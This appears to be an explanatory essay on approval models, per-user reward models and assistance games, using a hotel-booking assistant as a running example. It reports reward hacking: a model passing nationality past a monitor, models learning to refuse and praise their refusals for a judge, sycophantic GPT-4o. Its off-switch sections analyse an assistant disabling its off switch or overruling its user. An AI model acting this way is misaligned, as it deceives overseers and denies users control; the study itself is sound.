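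Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4. Their learned scores, which are partly sensitive to an irrelevant feature, are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. These scores rank the two common outputs correctly, so they look informative in everyday use, but a search for the highest score picks the worst of the three outputs.

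A veto is safer only while nothing searches for ways around it. If the worthless hotels are also the cheapest, and Rob books the cheapest plan that passes, Rob will find them just as reliably. The loan task included a monitor that penalised summaries for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still conveyed the applicant's nationality. For two applications that were otherwise identical, it described the Welsh applicant's finances as sound and the English applicant's as worrying. The model also hid the information when Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, so the monitor hadn't caused the hiding.

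### Evidence from learned scores and model judges

The same rise and fall appears when developers optimise language models against learned scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the gap between a learned score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the scoring model on fresh human feedback slowed the gap's growth, but each round helped less than the last.

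An imperfect score doesn't always make true quality fall as the search becomes more intensive. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a model gives every plan ten points too many, the ranking stays the same and searching does no harm. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the plans the search selects. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the search intensifies. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

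In one of their experiments, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score wrong only for those at the very top. True quality still declined as they picked the best-scoring response from larger and larger samples. When the score was wrong for just the top 5% and the sample had reached about 50 responses, choosing less greedily gave results about 10% better than always taking the top scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in quality on a standard set of mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong.

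These studies also offer remedies. Khalaf and colleagues choose at random among the candidates, giving higher scorers better odds, and tune how strongly the score affects those odds. The tuning needs a sample of true scores, so in Rob's case somebody would have to collect people's real reactions to some of the plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of responses unlike those the scoring model usually handles, and accuracy then kept improving as the number of candidates grew. For Alice, that might mean losing some good but unusual plans. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by how often their output beats a rival's. It gives a variant of picking the top scorer that provably eliminates the problem by that measure. So a system can benefit from searching with an imperfect approval model, but only if its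 builders plan for the model's errors.

Using a more intelligent judge does not by itself stop models from learning to exploit it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a strong language model as a stand-in for true opinion, trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, and then trained other models to score well with those judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every trained model came to score highly with its own judge while its scores from the stand-in fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the models trained with them also scored highly with the stand-in. But when the researchers read the responses of one of the best-scoring models, they found that it had learned to refuse requests and add praise for its own refusals.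 The same model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that used a different judge. After the judges were trained, both kinds had agreed with the stand-in almost equally well on a fixed test of accuracy, so the test gave little warning of these results.

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Those ratings expressed users' real approval, so the flattery didn't depend on a judge misreading people.

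One reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting scored answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins above otherwise similar answers. This small scoring error led the models to mention the creatures although nobody had asked for them, and the habit spread to answers for users who had not chosen that setting, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. OpenAI removed the signal, but its next model had started training before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

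### What keeps the component bounded

Drexler expects the development process to keep components narrow. In his design system, no component has the task of improving its own structure or bringing about a preferred state of the world. Work outside a component's task wastes resources, so developers who select for efficiency discourage it. This is a good reason to doubt that an approval model will develop projects of its own, but people could still connect the model to something else.

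Four limits keep an approval model a mere component, and each is easy to remove. First, its input is narrow, such as the description of one plan. A developer who wants better predictions may let it read Alice's mail, which would start to turn it into a model of one individual. Second, it has no memory, so each verdict is independent of earlier ones unless somebody stores Alice's reactions and feeds them back in. Third, it has no power to act, though it gains some in practice if Rob automatically pays for any plan that scores above 90. Fourth, it can reject plans but not propose them, though it starts to influence what is proposed if the planner generates plans to raise the score.

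Connecting the model to a payment card or a plan generator doesn't change the model, but it does change how well the argument for "own goals" applies. The argument's first premise is that the stored model explains what the system does. When Rob uses the model as a veto, it explains why Rob rejects some hotels, while Alice's request explains why Rob is looking for one at all. When Rob searches thousands of plans for the one the model scores highest, the model explains most of what Rob books. This still doesn't establish the fourth premise, that Rob follows the model against Alice's current wishes. That premise would hold if Alice asked for a small hotel and Rob booked a large one because people in general approve of large ones.

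For some tasks, even a well-bounded approval model may not be possible. Drexler concedes that it may be fairly simple to describe what people would approve of in a self-driving car, but that the criteria may be "intractable" for a task that could affect society widely. A model for broad use has to account for people's diverse preferences and for their approval and disapproval of one another's preferences. He still thinks such models could do much to prevent *perverse instantiation*, in which a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that nobody wanted. Alice's hotel is a fairly simple case, because the result matters mostly to her. A plan to rebuild a city's housing is much harder, because residents disagree about what would be good and about whose approval should count. Nearly every such plan would concern people, and the model could seldom predict their approval with confidence,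 so Drexler's rule would send almost all such plans to a person.

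## How a system learns one person's preferences

From an approval model built on what people in general have written, Rob can learn that travellers want a working lock, but not whether Alice would accept a longer walk for a quieter room, because travellers disagree about that. Rob needs a *per-user reward model*, a function that scores outputs by how well they suit one user. Developers usually fit this function to comparisons, since most people find it easier to pick the better of two hotels than to score each one out of 100.

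### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, every option has a score *r*, and the probability that someone chooses option A over option B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A large lead for A means that a person chooses it consistently, but not necessarily that they care much about it. Alice might always choose a room with a bath but hardly mind when there isn't one.

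Pooling everyone's comparisons causes problems. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful qualifications. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split by scoring direct answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would produce the same gap if every person chose the direct answer six times in ten. A system that picks the highest-scoring answer will be direct with everyone, including the 40% who prefer qualifications.

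Pooling can also hide a strong preference completely. If half of travellers want a lively hotel as much as the other half want a quiet one, their choices cancel out, and the fitted model gives noise no weight.

### One person's weights

A common remedy is to share some parts of the score between users and fit the rest to each person. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write the reward for user *i* as a weighted sum of shared *basis functions*:

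*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵢ₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*ᵢ₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵢₖφₖ(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the request and *y* is a possible response. Each basis function φ scores one aspect of the response in the same way for everybody, and the weights *w* express how much this user cares about each aspect. Training produces both the basis functions and the weights, so the basis functions need not match any named aspect. As an example, suppose that for hotels φ₁ measures quiet and φ₂ measures distance from the venue.

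Rob's weights for Alice are (2, −1), meaning she likes quiet and dislikes distance about half as much. She is choosing between the Garden Hotel and the Station Hotel. The Garden scores 0.5 higher on quiet and 0.2 higher on distance, so its lead is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) = 0.69, Rob predicts a 0.69 probability that she will choose the Garden.

Alice chooses the Station. Rob now adjusts the weights to make that choice more probable:

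new weights = old weights + α × (1 − P) × (features of the chosen hotel − features of the rejected one)

P is the probability Rob gave to the choice Alice made, here 0.31, and α is a step size, set here to 1. The weights therefore move by 0.69 × (−0.5, −0.2), to about (1.66, −1.14). The Garden's lead falls to 0.6 and its predicted probability to 0.65. If she had picked the Garden, as Rob expected, the weights would have moved less than half as far, to about (2.16, −0.94).

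Both weights changed because one choice can't show whether Alice cares less about quiet than Rob thought or more about distance. To find out, Rob needs a different comparison, such as two equally quiet hotels at different distances. That is easy enough with two weights, but a realistic model has many more, and Alice may book only a handful of hotels a year.

### Making do with little data

Cai and colleagues sort the existing methods into two families and propose a third.

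The simplest approach is to put a profile in the prompt. A shared model receives a description of Alice, or some of her past choices, along with the request. It needs no training on her data and can work from a short history. But because the model doesn't change, the result depends entirely on how much the description reveals. Cai and colleagues argue that with little feedback, this approach can only place Alice in a rough category of user. Gârbacea adds that long histories have to be shortened to fit in the prompt, and that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its underlying reasoning.

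Another approach gives Alice her own parameters, such as a small add-on network or a whole separate model. This can capture finer detail, but it needs many comparisons from Alice. With only a few, the parameters will fit coincidences in her choices. If the three hotels she chose all happened to have a rooftop bar, Rob may start looking for rooftop bars.

*Meta Reward Modeling*, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, learns a good starting point for everyone's weights. It needs several comparisons from each of many other users, but only a few from Alice. During training, the method treats each existing user as a newcomer and divides that user's comparisons into two sets. It begins with shared starting weights, adjusts them on the first set in a few steps like the one Rob took above, and checks the adjusted weights against the second set. It then changes the starting weights and the basis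 functions so that the same few steps would have worked better. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more, because otherwise the starting point would suit the majority but not them. In the researchers' tests on datasets of personal preferences, the method predicted choices better than the earlier approaches.

With this method, Rob's model of Alice is based entirely on other people's preferences until she makes her first choice, and mostly on theirs for some time afterwards. Calling the file "Alice's preferences" exaggerates how much of it came from her.

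Other people's data also has to be of the right kind. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when a system can learn shared basis functions and individual weights together as efficiently as possible. The condition is that users' weights together cover every direction in which a change to the basis functions could alter somebody's best response. Suppose that everyone Rob has learned from values quiet and a good desk in the same proportion. Rob can learn only the combined appeal of the two from their choices, and will serve a newcomer badly if she wants a good desk but doesn't mind noise.

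Kang proves that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a fixed group of users who each have a clearly best response. The measure is *regret*, the total value lost by recommending something other than the best option. When users are diverse enough, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate has regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When they aren't, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. A per-user model therefore depends on the differences between users that pooling averages away.

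### How well per-user models work

The evidence that personalisation helps is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on one benchmark, while Kang cites other work in which ordinary models often matched or beat personalised ones.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to separate personal fit from general quality. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle, and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer to meet the list and another to avoid it. A reward model passes an item if it ranks the first answer higher. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the second kind scored somewhat lower. On personal fit, the first kind averaged more than 4.8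 out of 5 and the second less than 1.5.

Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers, achieved the best result in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could see the list of what the user wanted, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the items were not ambiguous.

The 75.94% score shows how well a model can do without knowing the person, since the models in the main test had no information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain the score by the overlap between personal wishes and general good sense, as when a user with a problem at work wants advice about talking to the supervisor. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate trained model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes. In all three areas, the reward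 models that the researchers had trained for personalisation didn't beat the score Gemini-3-Flash got without a profile.

As with approval models, accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted the results when a system searched for the highest score. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model. The models' rankings on the benchmark correlated only weakly with their rankings in this task (0.26), though two older personal benchmarks predicted the task rankings less well. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second in the task.

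*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations instead of invented wishes. From 550 conversations by 50 users, language models extracted facts about each person, selected those relevant to a new request, and wrote a personalised reply. Paid annotators judged every stage. They considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given request, whereas the models selected 40–60%. In 54.6% of cases, the annotators rated the personalised reply no better than a generic one, even though it used only facts that most of them had marked as relevant. Some models mentioned a fact ("given your interest in machine learning") but left the advice unchanged. Several model judges gave higher ratings for this, while the human annotators were indifferent to it.

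Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict the human ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at just 0.325, so a model could hardly be expected to match them closely. The annotators were also strangers to the people whose conversations they read. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to judge on someone else's behalf, but finding out how well a model could predict the user's own verdict would require asking the user.

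### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Better data would help with all of this, but no amount of observation can separate what people want from how they go about getting it, because an observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent what a person wants as a reward function and how they pursue it as a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

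The hotel example shows how this works. Many versions of the choice formula multiply the difference in scores by a "rationality parameter" β. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a β of zero means choosing at random, and higher values mean choosing the better option more reliably. Now compare two explanations of Alice's choices between the Garden and the Station:

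- She likes quiet and tends to choose what she likes: weights (2, −1), β = 1, so P(Garden) = σ(1 × 0.8) = 0.69.
- She likes noise and tends to choose what she dislikes: weights (−2, 1), β = −1, so P(Garden) = σ(−1 × −0.8) = 0.69.

The two explanations make the same prediction for this pair of hotels and every other pair, so watching Alice for longer won't show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

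A preference for simpler explanations barely counts against the second one, absurd as it seems. The standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and the second explanation only adds two minus signs to the first. An explanation on which Alice wants nothing, and books hotels as she does for no reason, is simpler still, because it requires only a description of her behaviour. A sensible account of Alice is longer because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes, and how big those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct model of a person would have to contain many such details, so a rule that favours simplicity tends to favour the wrong explanations.

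People still manage to work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like, and that a machine needs such assumptions too. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people are more likely to choose what suits them better. Even if Rob asks Alice directly, Rob has to assume that she understood the question and meant what she said, because her answer is also behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make the mistakes expected of someone with limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices that followed longer thought. This assumption is more realistic, but a developer still has to make it about Alice, and her choices can't confirm it.

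### Clicks and endorsement

In practice, preferences are hard to infer from behavior because people sometimes act against their own wishes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

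One model of an online platform divides the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real preferences. After each item, the thoughtful self may want to stop, but if the item appealed to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next. Suppose Alice watches travel videos. Each video she has a use for is worth 2 to her, the others are worth nothing, and every video takes time she values at 1.

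| Version of the site | Useful videos per visit | Videos watched on impulse | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop watching | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More useful | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen her visit from six videos to nine, but one makes her worse off and the other makes her better off. A platform that measures only viewing can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, until she watches nine on impulse each time, a visit will leave her worse off than staying away. Her thoughtful self can foresee this, so she will abruptly stop coming. The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy and has no interest in profit, but it fails because it assumes that people want whatever they consume.

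Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the ten the site's ranking algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent reading. Users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by about half a standard deviation, and more hostility to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

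A later study of the same site under its new name, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), suggests one way this could happen. Some users, Democrats especially, reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm may count those replies as interest and show them more such posts. The data fits this explanation but doesn't establish that the replies are the cause.

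Ranking posts by what people *say* they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues built such a feed from the same posts, it was less angry and hostile, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

Rob would face the same problem if it learned from Alice's browsing. She may spend half an hour looking at photographs of a palace hotel that she would be embarrassed to put on expenses. A model that predicts her clicks perfectly would then be wrong about her wishes from the first day, before she has changed or the data has aged. This supports the third premise of the argument for "own goals", that a stored model can diverge from the principal's current wishes.

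### Whether there is a stable function to learn

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt our assumption so far that Alice has a definite set of preferences, however hard to find. They think people construct preferences as needed from reasons and values such as health, beauty or loyalty. A reward function records the resulting preferences but not the reasons for them. If Alice chose a quiet hotel because she had a talk to prepare, the weight on "quiet" will mislead Rob when she travels for a friend's wedding.

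Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a small extra payment for moving would decide the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. A single numerical score can't represent this, because one option must score higher or the two must tie, and any small bonus would break a tie. The researchers cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

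Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects one possible reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, which is to assume that people have a utility function and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri objects that this assumption is itself a claim about values, which the data cannot support, and that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's work on conflicting values shows it to be false. Keeping several separate scores instead of one only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act, and it must then either weigh the scores against each other or leave the choice to a person.

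"False" is too strong, since philosophers still dispute whether values are incommensurable or just very hard to compare. The distinction matters less than it seems for building an assistant, because either way Alice will have no settled preference about some choices. A reward model will score those choices anyway, with nothing to show that the scores are made up.

The best reply is that most errands aren't like this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept scalar rewards in narrow settings such as buying groceries and planning travel. In these settings, people will trade comfort against time and quality against cost, and if a system of limited scope learns the trade-off badly, the damage stays local. Spizzirri likewise accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that somebody monitors from outside.

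Rough weights can also be good enough. Suppose Rob's weights are wrong by 0.4 for quiet and 0.2 for distance, so it books the Garden when the Station would have suited Alice better. By her true weights, the loss is at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, because if the Station had led by more than that, Rob would have chosen it despite the errors. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to prove that a small set of language models can contain a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting of a fixed list of qualities. A company could offer Alice a few ready-made assistants to try, and she could pick one without handing over years of data.

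These guarantees depend on the list of qualities being right. If Alice needs step-free access and no basis function measures it, the guarantees don't limit her loss. They also get weaker as the options become more varied, because the same error in a weight causes a larger loss when the hotels differ more.

The weights also don't carry over to larger decisions. A reward model for hotels captures how Alice trades quiet against distance on a work trip. If the conference falls on her sister's birthday, Rob could add "family" as another basis function, and the formula would score both going and staying home. But Alice may not have decided yet how much the conference or the birthday matters to her, and she might reasonably want to decide that herself.

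## Assistance games and the claim that the assistant has no objectives of its own

With a fitted reward model, Rob books whatever option scores highest, even when Alice would rather decide for herself. An *assistance game* is a formal model in which Alice and Rob share one reward function but only Alice knows it, so Rob has to learn about it while working for her. Supporters hope this gives Rob a lasting reason for *deference*, which means letting Alice decide or overrule it when it could act on its own estimate.

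### Russell's principles and two claims about objectives

Stuart Russell proposes assistance games as a replacement for what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine achieves it. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he describes a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, although nobody gave it the objective of surviving.

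Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles for building machines differently, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

Russell interprets the third principle broadly, counting commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as behaviour. People can therefore still give explicit instructions in this design, but the assistant uses them to infer preferences. When Alice says "book the Garden Hotel", Rob treats her words as very good evidence about what she wants, and acts on what it concludes from them.

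Russell also makes two claims about objectives that are easy to confuse. The first is that machines have no objectives until people supply them, which Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* gives as the reason AI researchers had to put objectives into machines. The second is that a machine built on the three principles has no objectives beyond those of the people it serves. In the Scientific American article, such a machine has "no purpose of its own", and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contrasts it with an employee, whose separate interests the employer has to manage with incentives.

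The claim that an assistant has no objectives beyond Alice's has to rest on the assistant's design. It is not enough that machines start without objectives, because that is just as true of the coffee robot, and Russell expects disasters from machines whose objectives people inserted. The premise may not even hold for trained systems, which can pick up aims that nobody chose.

### The game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by these parts:

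- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the human, *a*ᴴ, and another for the assistant, *a*ᴿ
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, each of which describes one thing the human might want
- a probability distribution from which the game draws the first state and the true θ, which only the human sees
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
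- a shared reward R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Both players try to maximise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, the discounted sum of the rewards at each step. The assistant can't compute this directly without knowing θ, so it keeps a belief *b*(θ), a probability for each possible θ. When the human acts, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

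new *b*(θ) ∝ old *b*(θ) × P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, θ)

The last term is the *human model*. It gives the probability that a person who wanted θ would act this way in this state.

Suppose Rob thinks Alice is equally likely to care most about distance or about quiet. She sorts a list of hotels by distance. According to Rob's human model, 80% of people who care most about distance would do that, as would 20% of people who care most about quiet. Rob's probability that she cares most about distance rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

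If Rob could never learn any more about θ, it could average over the possibilities and maximise the result, and its uncertainty would make no difference to what it did. Russell's argument depends on Rob being able to get more evidence. Rob may then do better by waiting, asking, or choosing an action partly for what Alice's response will reveal.

Alice also knows that Rob is watching, and she may act to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that what the assistant should learn from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. For example, if Alice sorts every list by distance out of habit, Rob should learn nothing from the sorting.

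### Why Rob should ask before booking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple assistance game. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

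*Human Compatible* illustrates the game with a hotel booking, an example Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Its worth to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

- If Rob books at once, the expected worth is the midpoint of the range, which is 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the worth is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel. She then says yes, and it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. The expected worth is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

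Asking beats booking by 8, the expected loss that Alice's refusals prevent. If the assistant booked without asking, it would have a 40% chance of making a bad booking, and a bad booking loses 20 on average.

In general, let G be the chance that the plan is good multiplied by its average worth when it is good, and let L be the chance that it is bad multiplied by its average loss when it is bad. In this example, G is 18 and L is 8. If Alice always chooses correctly, asking is worth G, booking is worth G − L, and doing nothing is worth 0, so asking beats the better of the other two options by the smaller of G and L. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this advantage is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

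The same reasoning explains why Rob would respect the off switch without being programmed to. If Alice presses it, the plan was bad for her, and Rob's only aim is to do what is good for her. The argument works only because her choice depends on U. If a random power cut stopped half of Rob's bookings, leaving them exposed to it would be worth only 5, and Rob would do better to guard against it.

Asking helps less as Rob becomes more confident, and not at all once Rob is certain. If the hotel's worth lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The game also ignores the burden of interrupting Alice. If each interruption lowered the payoff by 1, Rob should still ask about the first hotel but not the second.

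### When Alice makes mistakes

Alice might misread the message or press the wrong button. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for the value of asking that covers any belief about the plan and any pattern of human error. Suppose that she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad. She then accepts a good hotel only 1 − *e* of the time and accepts a bad one *e* of the time, so asking is worth

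18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*

Asking is worse than booking at once, which has a value of 10, when *e* is above 8/26, or about 0.31. For any plan that looks good on average, the threshold is L/(G + L).

| Possible worth of the hotel | Booking at once | Asking Alice | Error rate above which booking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41*e* | 1.2% |
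| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01*e* | 0.01% |

An assistant that is almost sure of its plan will stop asking even a very reliable person.

The kind of mistake Alice makes also matters, because only careless refusal can make asking worse than booking at once. If she is busy and approves everything, asking is worth 18 − 8 = 10, the same as booking at once. But if she never accepts a bad hotel and turns down more than 44% of the good ones, Rob does better by not asking. An assistant of this kind then bypasses her because it predicts she will say no when she should say yes, even though the off switch was meant to protect her power to say no.

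Assuming a single error rate probably makes the problem look worse than it is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human allows the plan with probability σ(U/β), where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model and a higher β now means more mistakes. With β at 10, Alice would wrongly refuse a hotel worth 5 to her 38% of the time, but one worth 60 only about once in 400 times, so she would mostly make mistakes when she has little to lose. The researchers also accept that some people's choices shouldn't count. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

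*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, because the robot is uncertain in every row of the table and each row still has an error rate at which it stops asking.

### Neth's case that deference is not guaranteed

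The proof that a robot will defer requires more than uncertainty. Neth identifies three further assumptions and drops each in turn: the robot maximises expected utility, it is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation (the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence), and it learns the human's actual preferences from her choice.

The first two support the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The theorem can fail for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, because such an agent may prefer not to look at evidence that could mislead it. Neth thinks people might want assistants that are cautious in this way, since many people are too. The theorem can also fail if the agent gives any probability to updating wrongly. A realistic agent should allow for this possibility, because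 exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable and hardware can malfunction.

Rob may also ask Alice and still not learn what she really wants. It might mishear her, or she might be lying or fooling herself about what she would enjoy. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, Rob does better to book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%.

Neth distinguishes listening to Alice's answer, which does no harm, from deferring to it. If 2% of answers mislead, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while booking regardless of her answer is worth 40. Suppose that Rob asks and Alice says no. By Bayes' rule, there is now an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. But a wrong booking would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while a right one would leave her 45 better off. Booking therefore still has an expected worth of 2.8, so Rob books the hotel even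 though he believes she probably dislikes it.

This choice is rational given Rob's beliefs, and an outsider might agree if Rob's starting belief was reasonable. If the starting belief was strange, Rob has overruled her for no good reason. Neth objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the nearly impossible job of specifying a correct reward function, but they now have to specify a correct starting belief, which is presumably just as hard. He borrows an example from *Human Compatible*, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident assistant that recognizes that people's answers can be misleading might go ahead without asking anyone.

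The threshold L/(G + L) shows when this is likely. If Rob thinks a plan has a 99% chance of a gain of 100 and a 1% chance of a loss of 5,000, then G is 99 and L is 50, and Rob will ask unless people answer wrongly more than a third of the time. An assistant that gives weight to possible serious harm will tolerate a lot of human error. Neth's problem is most dangerous when the starting belief leaves out the harm, so Rob has no reason to ask about it. The result therefore supports giving assistants broad and pessimistic starting beliefs, but designers may still get them wrong.

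Neth leaves open whether decision theory describes current AI systems. Nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility, so a proof about assistance games would apply only to assistants built to play them.

### Assistants that play the game

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in an environment modelled on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

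An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

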